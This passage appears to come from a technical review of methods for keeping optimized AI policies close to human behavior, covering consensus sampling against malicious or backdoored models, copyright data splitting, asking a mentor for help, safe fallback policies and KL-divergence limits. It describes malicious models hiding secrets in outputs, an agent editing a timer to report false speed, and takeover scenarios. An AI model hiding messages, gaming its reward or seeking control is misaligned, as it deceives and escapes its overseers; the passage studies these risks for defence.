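Kalai and colleagues also prove that any other way of combining the models must either abstain more often or have a larger worst-case multiplier. For example, a different rule that never abstains must give some response y a probability higher than g(y)/Z. The s models that assign y the lowest probabilities might be the safe ones, and relative to them, the rule's multiplier exceeds 1/Z.

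With s = 1, the method uses the minimum, as the pessimistic imitator does, and a single safe model is enough to limit the risk. But one malicious model can then force constant abstention by giving almost no probability to anything the others would write. The guarantee against frequent abstention requires a safe majority.

### Two small tests

In the first experiment, two honest sources and one malicious source produced 64-bit strings, and the malicious source hid a secret of 1 to 16 bits in its strings. The method suppressed longer secrets more strongly, as the theory predicts. An honest source matches a one-bit secret by chance half the time, so the method has little to suppress. With a 16-bit secret, an honest source matches only about once in 65,536 strings.

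The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an openly available image model. Two sources generated ordinary images from 30 prompts, and a third hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in each of its images. Consensus sampling never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1, 23% with R = 2, 10% with R = 3 and none with R = 4.

Kalai and colleagues fairly describe this experiment as a sanity check. Both honest sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the malicious source assigned probability one to its own image and zero to every other image. Z is then almost exactly 1/2, so the expected abstention rates are 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. The results are consistent with these rates, given how few prompts were tested. A harder test would use different honest models and an attacker that imitates them.

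### When harmless models disagree

The main weakness of consensus sampling is that even harmless language models may overlap very little on long responses, because small differences in style add up. Suppose two models repeatedly choose between two equally good words, one picking the first word 50% of the time and the other 51%. They overlap by 99% on a single choice, 75% on 1,000 choices and 0.2% on 100,000. An imitator that takes the minimum of the two models' probabilities separately at each choice does much worse, with a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 choices without asking for help.

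Real models might do somewhat better than this example suggests, because a good model tends to continue in the style of the text so far. Kalai and colleagues also expect more overlap on short or tightly specified answers, such as a yes-or-no decision or a chemical formula.

To increase overlap on longer answers, they suggest having a small, trusted model write the response while several large models only give short hints or check the result. Developers could also train all the models to stay close to the small one. These ideas are untested. A cruder option is to multiply every acceptance probability by 2^L, capped at one, but this also multiplies the risk bound by 2^L. With R = 10 and L = 10, the bound is 10,240 times the safe models' average risk.

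### The copyright method

Consensus sampling extends a technique for copyright protection. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) split the training data into two parts so that each copyrighted work appears in only one. They train a model on each part, then give every output a probability proportional to the smaller of the probabilities the two models assign it. For any copyrighted work, one of the models was trained without it and would reproduce it only by chance.

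If the total variation distance between the two models is c, the combined model is at most 1/(1 − c) times as likely to reproduce a work as the model trained without it. For example, if each model outputs a poem from its own data half the time and otherwise samples from a distribution that both share, c is 0.5 and the factor is 2. But the combined model outputs neither poem, because each poem has zero probability under one of the models.

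*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy this definition of protection and still enable verbatim copying. The guarantee doesn't cover a series of prompts, or even a single prompt that draws on a work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. The lack of a guarantee for a series of prompts also matters for agents, whose work consists of many successive responses.

Splitting the data works for copyright because only one model can learn to copy a given work. It doesn't help with actions that no human has taken, because those actions are missing from both parts. Under Laplace's rule, a model trained on 10,000 observations that don't include a particular action gives that action a probability of 1/10,002. If the observations are split evenly between two models, each gives it a probability of 1/5,002, so requiring the models to agree makes the action about twice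 as likely as under the single model.

### Removing abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns a response. If all R attempts fail, it keeps the rejected candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities, up to s of them. For each candidate, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities that the models assign to it, then returns the candidate with the largest sum.

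This adds a term to the risk bound:

risk ≤ R · (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R · ρ,

where ρ is the chance that this last step returns something unsafe. The paper treats the extra term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially with R. That is true only if Z isn't tiny. With Z = 0.1 and R = 10, the factor in front of ρ is 35%. Reducing it to one in a million takes 132 attempts, or about 13,800 if Z is 0.001. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the safe models overlap least, which is also when ordinary consensus sampling abstains most.

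The last step can even favor a malicious model. Suppose two honest models have no overlap and a third always writes the same compromised program. Consensus sampling with s = 2 and R = 2 would abstain every time. The new method keeps both rejected candidates and returns the one with the highest probability under any single model. The compromised program has a probability of one under the malicious model, so the method returns it whenever it is among the two candidates, which happens 56% of the time. Picking a model at random would return it 33% of the time.

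In the paper's experiments, the new method had an average "safe rate" of 77%, compared with 13% for consensus sampling, which abstained 76% of the time. But the safe rate is the share of prompts for which the final response came from a safe model, so abstentions count as failures, and so do harmless responses written by a malicious model. The researchers simulated the malicious models by altering the probabilities of ordinary ones. Another version of the method learns which models to exclude, but it needs someone to identify unsafe responses afterward, which is impossible for the undetectable flaws that motivated consensus sampling.

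### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Models can agree in a situation that is new to all of them, so an alternative is to ask for help when the situation is unfamiliar. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can consult a mentor at any step and whose objective is to avoid irreparable mistakes nearly as well as the mentor does.

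The paper first proves that this is impossible in general unless the agent keeps asking at a steady rate. For example, an environment might have 10,000 types of situation, each with its own correct action, where learning one reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 of these types, and about half its guesses are wrong. Even if each wrong guess has only a one-in-40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance of surviving a million steps is about one in 77,000.

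Success becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and if an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent then follows its best prediction of the mentor, but asks the mentor whenever it hasn't seen the mentor take the predicted action in a sufficiently similar situation. If "similar" means within a distance ε, a wrong action adds at most L·ε to the chance of catastrophe, where L measures how quickly safety can change between situations. The agent doesn't need to know L. As the run gets longer, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks.

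In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend this to earning reward in a world that never resets. They prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, even when some mistakes are permanent. The number of questions the agent asks depends heavily on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions if one number is enough and 530,000 if it takes ten.

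These assumptions exclude much of what makes the Bayesian imitator unsafe. A class simple enough to learn can't contain every program, so it can't contain, for every policy, a version that switches to new behavior after an arbitrary event. The similarity measure also has to reflect the events that matter. If it ignores the date, the agent will treat the first day of a new year as familiar and won't ask for help.

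### Falling back on a safe policy

When there is no time to ask a mentor, a system can still switch to a more cautious policy. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot a conservative policy trained on earlier data or in a simulator. Before each action, the robot adds the amount of unsafe behavior so far to a pessimistic estimate of how much more would follow if it took the action and then used the conservative policy. If the total reaches a fixed limit, the robot uses the conservative policy immediately.

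Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. They assume that the conservative policy is safe, that the robot's movements obey known limits on smoothness, and that the uncertainty estimates are reliable. In practice, they estimate uncertainty from disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks. The method stayed within its budget on five simulated tasks and on a real remote-controlled race car that had to avoid tires. On the car, it also earned roughly twice the conservative policy's reward.

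A limit on expected cost still allows rare disasters. If a crash has a cost of 100 and the limit is 1, a robot can crash in one episode out of 100.

A plain imitator might work as a fallback for a language agent, but only if it takes over early enough. In the teacher experiment, Mixtral itself predicted more silence after a few silent exchanges, so handing control back to it then would probably have continued the silence. The race-car method avoids handing over too late by checking, before each action, that the conservative policy could still recover afterward.

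### Errors that the models share

The methods differ mainly in what designers have to trust and in what the system does when it is unsure:

| Method | What designers must trust | Response to disagreement or novelty | Effect of an error that all the models share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum over an ensemble | At least one model rules out the harm | Asks a human | The harmful action remains possible |
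| Consensus sampling (Kalai and colleagues) | At least s models are safe | Abstains | The harmful response can pass |
| Data splitting (Vyas and colleagues) | Each work is in only one part of the data | Lowers the output's probability | The copied text can pass |
| Reliable Consensus Sampling | A safe majority with enough overlap | Returns a rejected candidate | The harmful response can pass |
| Asking when unfamiliar (Plaut and colleagues) | The mentor and the measure of similarity | Asks the mentor | The agent still asks if the situation looks new |
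| Conservative fallback (Wendl and colleagues) | The fallback policy and the uncertainty estimates | Switches policy | The switch may come too late |

The teacher experiment also shows that optimized models can easily share an error. All three agents with a budget of 20 nats learned to stay silent, so consensus sampling among them would probably have returned silence. Their agreement came from a shared reward and base model, so it was not evidence that silence was good teaching.

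Kalai and colleagues expect consensus sampling to work better against backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behavior) than against jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safety training). An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models, but some jailbreaks already work on many models from different developers.

Models from different groups, trained on different data by different methods, are more likely to fail independently, which makes their agreement good evidence of safety. But their outputs are also likely to overlap less, so the system abstains more often.

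## What closeness to human behavior costs and leaves unprotected

The repairs in the previous sections all try to keep the optimized policy close to what people do. Suppose one of them worked perfectly, so that the base policy β equaled the human policy τ. A KL limit would then rule out everything people have zero probability of doing. The safety argument would still depend on its first premise, that people would not do the harmful act. Developers would also still need useful work from a system that has to stay close to people.

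### What the demonstrators must never attempt

Cohen and colleagues' argument requires only that the demonstrators never attempt a specified outcome X. They can lie, cut corners or write bad code without weakening the case that the system won't do X. But the argument offers no protection against lying or bad code, and extending it to another harm requires evidence that people never attempt that harm either.

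The premise is about attempts rather than successes, which affects how much KL divergence an optimizer needs. Suppose one person in 10,000 would try to break into a bank's payment system, and one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. The human policy then succeeds one time in ten million, and an optimizer can make success certain with a KL divergence of 16.1 nats, of which 9.2 make the attempt certain and 6.9 make it succeed. If people never try and can't succeed by accident, no finite KL divergence is enough.

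Cohen and Hutter state the premise in its strongest form. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did, so an imitator that did both would be an extremely poor imitation. This is convincing for plain imitation, but some of the protection comes from what humans are unable to do. They argue that if an imitator wrote a story about a superintelligent AI taking over the world, the story would be harmless even if the character's actions went straight to an internet terminal, because human authors can't write a plan that works. An optimizer rewarded for plans that work would look for the rare continuation that contains one.

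A model of people in general also includes the worst of them. If the base policy imitates a person drawn at random from 8 billion, and only one of them would certainly do X, a policy can make X certain with a KL divergence of just 22.8 nats from the base policy. Developers can choose their demonstrators more carefully, but selecting them with a prompt is unreliable. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an online post, suggests asking a language model to continue the writing of a good person with a task to accomplish, but notes that the model might instead produce someone who only believes they are good. Asking for an extremely capable person increases the risk, since the model might produce a biologist whose invention makes engineered pandemics easier.

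The human policy can give a harmful combination of actions a probability τ(X) well above zero even if no human would plan it. Suppose an office worker asks for access to a customer database 20% of the time, makes a backup copy 10% of the time, silences a noisy security alert 5% of the time and opens a file-sharing link 10% of the time, each for innocent and unrelated reasons. All four happen together about once in 10,000 times, and the combination exposes the customers' data.

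At large scale, even very unlikely events happen regularly. A person who makes 1,000 decisions a day, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, would cause one about every 2,700 years. A million perfect copies of that person would cause one a day on average, without any optimization. Optimization can make this much worse. A KL budget of 0.1 nats per episode lets the probability of a one-in-a-billion act rise to about 0.7% per episode, or roughly 7,000 such acts in a million episodes.

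Running many copies also changes the imitated people's situation. *Just imitate humans*, another online post, proposes recording what a group of people type in response to images, videos and other material, learning their policy, and running many fast copies of it, perhaps to prevent others from building dangerous AI. One critic replied that people are fairly benign when they have little power over others, but that this changes quickly in unusual cases. Someone who has never abused power may never have had any, so their recorded behavior may provide little evidence of what they would do as a million fast copies. If they would abuse power in that situation, a perfect model of them would too.

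### The same price for help and harm

KL divergence measures how unfamiliar a behavior is, and useful behavior can be as unfamiliar as harmful behavior. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Google estimated that a human would have played AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game with a probability of one in 10,000, and gave the same estimate for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which he won. Playing either move with certainty would require a KL divergence of ln(10,000) ≈ 9.2 nats from a perfect model of human players.

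Suppose an agent must speed up a slow program, and its reward is the measured speed. Suppose also that human programmers would find a certain new algorithm one time in 10,000, edit the timer to report a false speed equally often, and otherwise make an ordinary fix.

| | New algorithm | Edited timer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the human policy | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| KL divergence needed to make it certain | 9.2 nats | 9.2 nats |
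| Largest probability with a budget of 1 nat | 16% | 16% |
| Largest probability with a density-ratio cap of 100 | 1% | 1% |

The "new algorithm" and "edited timer" columns must be identical because the formulas contain only the probabilities under π and β. Chi-squared and Rényi divergences also depend only on these probabilities, so a stronger divergence that makes the cheating rarer also makes the discovery rarer.

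Only the reward distinguishes using the new algorithm from editing the timer. Suppose the ordinary fix gets a reward of 0.3, the new algorithm 0.9 and the edited timer 1, with a KL penalty weight of λ = 0.05. The optimal policy edits the timer 87% of the time and uses the new algorithm 12% of the time. If a corrected reward gave the edited timer zero, the optimal policy under the same penalty would use the new algorithm 94% of the time. The penalty was supposed to compensate for errors in the reward, but here it doesn't stop such an error from making the policy favor the harmful act over the helpful one.

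A harmful action can also require less KL divergence than a helpful one. If programmers edited the timer 1% of the time and found the algorithm one time in a million, a 10-nat limit on KL divergence would allow the agent to edit the timer every time but to use the algorithm at most 76% of the time.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes the same tradeoff for systems that sample from a model of human behavior. A system that returns one sample is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because a person is unlikely to do either. Choosing the best of many samples makes both more likely. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other optimizers when the human distribution is safe and a little selection is enough. That defense seems right, but it covers only tasks that people already do fairly well.

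Human likeness is not necessary for safety either, as move 37 shows. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI that follows instructions safely mainly needs to reject opportunities to go rogue, and that its motives for doing so need not resemble human ones. He compares such a system to an image classifier that makes some errors no person would make but is still reliable enough to use. But he concedes that strange motives make a system's behavior in new situations harder to predict, and he thinks relying on them in systems smarter than people would be extremely dangerous. Closeness to human behavior is therefore useful partly because it makes a system more predictable, even where it doesn't make each act safe.

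### The capability objection

In the online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants the AI to do what people can't. The reader argued that designers would need a more direct definition of good and bad to get good results from a superhuman system.

The objection applies even to a system that never does anything unusual. Suppose a Go program makes 100 moves in a game and always plays a move that experts would choose half the time. Each move adds 0.69 nats to the KL divergence, for a total of 69. Playing that consistently could make the program far stronger than any expert, but a limit of 69 nats would also let a system take, with certainty, an action that has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ under the human model. A limit high enough to allow skill at a long task therefore also allows harm.

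A stricter limit on each move would not solve this. If no move could become more than twice as likely as under the human policy, the program could still play all 100 of these moves, or any other harmful sequence of familiar ones. But it would play move 37, a good but unfamiliar move, at most once in 5,000 times.

The readers who disagreed about whether reward generalizes further than behavior also disagreed about this objection. If reward generalizes no further, staying close to normal behavior may sacrifice little capability, though the reader who held that view added that normal behavior isn't necessarily safe. The opposite view is more persuasive here because it leaves a lot of room for AI systems to reach normal ends by abnormal means. The reader who held it also thought there were limits to how much extrapolation anyone should want.

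Cohen and colleagues largely accept the objection. They write that avoiding radically inhuman behavior could limit what a superhuman system achieves, and that they have no roadmap to "A+ performance". They aim for performance that is decently superhuman and not catastrophic. This seems a reasonable goal for short tasks, because 10 nats are enough to pick the best of about 60,000 human attempts, which would be impressive in most jobs. However, if a person has a one-in-a-trillion chance of getting one step of a problem right, 10 nats raise that chance to at most 39%, and the problem may require a long series of such steps.

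*Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* points out that imitation can also fail for a more basic reason, which is that the AI may be unable to do a task the way a person does it. Suppose a person and an AI can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the AI can't use the person's method. Its imitation of the person will usually fail to solve the puzzle. If a cap on the density ratio holds the AI close to that imitation, the AI will usually fail too. A looser divergence lets it solve the puzzle but gives little assurance that it does so in a human way. A pessimistic imitator could ask a person for help with Sudoku, but asking would not have helped AlphaGo play better than Lee Sedol, because no one could have shown it how.

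People also get better at a task while they work on it. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* argues that a model with fixed weights can't reproduce this by imitation. The post describes a hypothetical language model trained on text with all linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks to read. It predicts that the model could not build on the textbooks' ideas, whereas a person could after weeks of study, because learning changes the brain. Critics replied that a model might write itself explanations and build on them, especially if reinforcement learning trained it to do so. Running the experiment would help settle the disagreement, but nobody in the discussion had done so. If the post is right, a KL penalty toward an imitator would work poorly for any long project in a new field, because the imitator would keep predicting a beginner's behavior and the penalty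 would discourage the optimized policy from acting like an expert.

Keeping a model close to its starting point during training can limit how much it improves, but it can also preserve existing abilities. *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system for mathematical reasoning, omits the KL penalty because a model that learns to reason at length can move far from where it started. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty for stability but reports that it can come to dominate training until the model almost stops improving. It therefore resets the reference model periodically, which gives up closeness to the original model. *APO* (2025) trained models that handle both images and text. Without the penalty, the model did better on visual mathematics problems for most of training but then began to decline, and it was consistently worse on general tests. The penalty therefore preserved abilities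 that the reward didn't measure. These experiments tested skill, so they don't show whether closeness also preserved restraint.

### Judging plans as well as words

A KL penalty on tokens can constrain a plan's wording more than its purpose. In another online discussion, a participant suspected that the penalty mostly keeps sentences natural, and that a model can therefore still write long, beautiful paragraphs that lead naturally to cheating. It may help to judge whether the plan itself is normal, in addition to its wording.

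If a fixed procedure gives every transcript a summary, the total divergence splits into two parts:

KL of transcripts = KL of summaries + average KL of transcripts that share a summary.

The first part measures how unusual the results are, and the second measures how unusual the ways of reaching them are. Designers could limit the first tightly and the second loosely, which would let a system reach ordinary results in unusual ways.

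In the programming example, suppose people make the program much faster 1% of the time, and the new algorithm is one of the rarer ways they do it. They still edit the timer one time in 10,000. Designers now apply the density-ratio cap of 100 to summaries and leave the methods unrestricted. The summary "made the program much faster" can rise from 1% to 100%, and the agent can use the new algorithm every time, but "edited the timer" can't rise above 1%. The same cap on whole transcripts limited both the new algorithm and timer editing to 1%.

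The summaries separate the new algorithm from the edited timer only because the helpful act has a common description and the harmful one doesn't. A tight limit on summaries would suppress the first cure for a disease, because both the result and the method are unfamiliar, but it would readily allow a common kind of fraud. The separation also depends on how detailed the summaries are. "Finished the task" describes both acts, while a summary that names the algorithm makes the discovery as rare as the cheating again.

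If the summarizer mistakenly describes some versions of the edited timer as a faster program, the optimizer will favor those versions because they earn the highest reward and escape the cap. Developers would also need to know how often people produce each summary. A few hundred thousand human transcripts are enough to estimate a probability of one in 10,000, but no feasible sample would be large enough to estimate one in a billion.

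The closest tested method is Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty on visited states. It has the same limitation as a check on summaries, because a state that people rarely reach adds to the divergence whether it is a medical emergency or an unusually good recovery.
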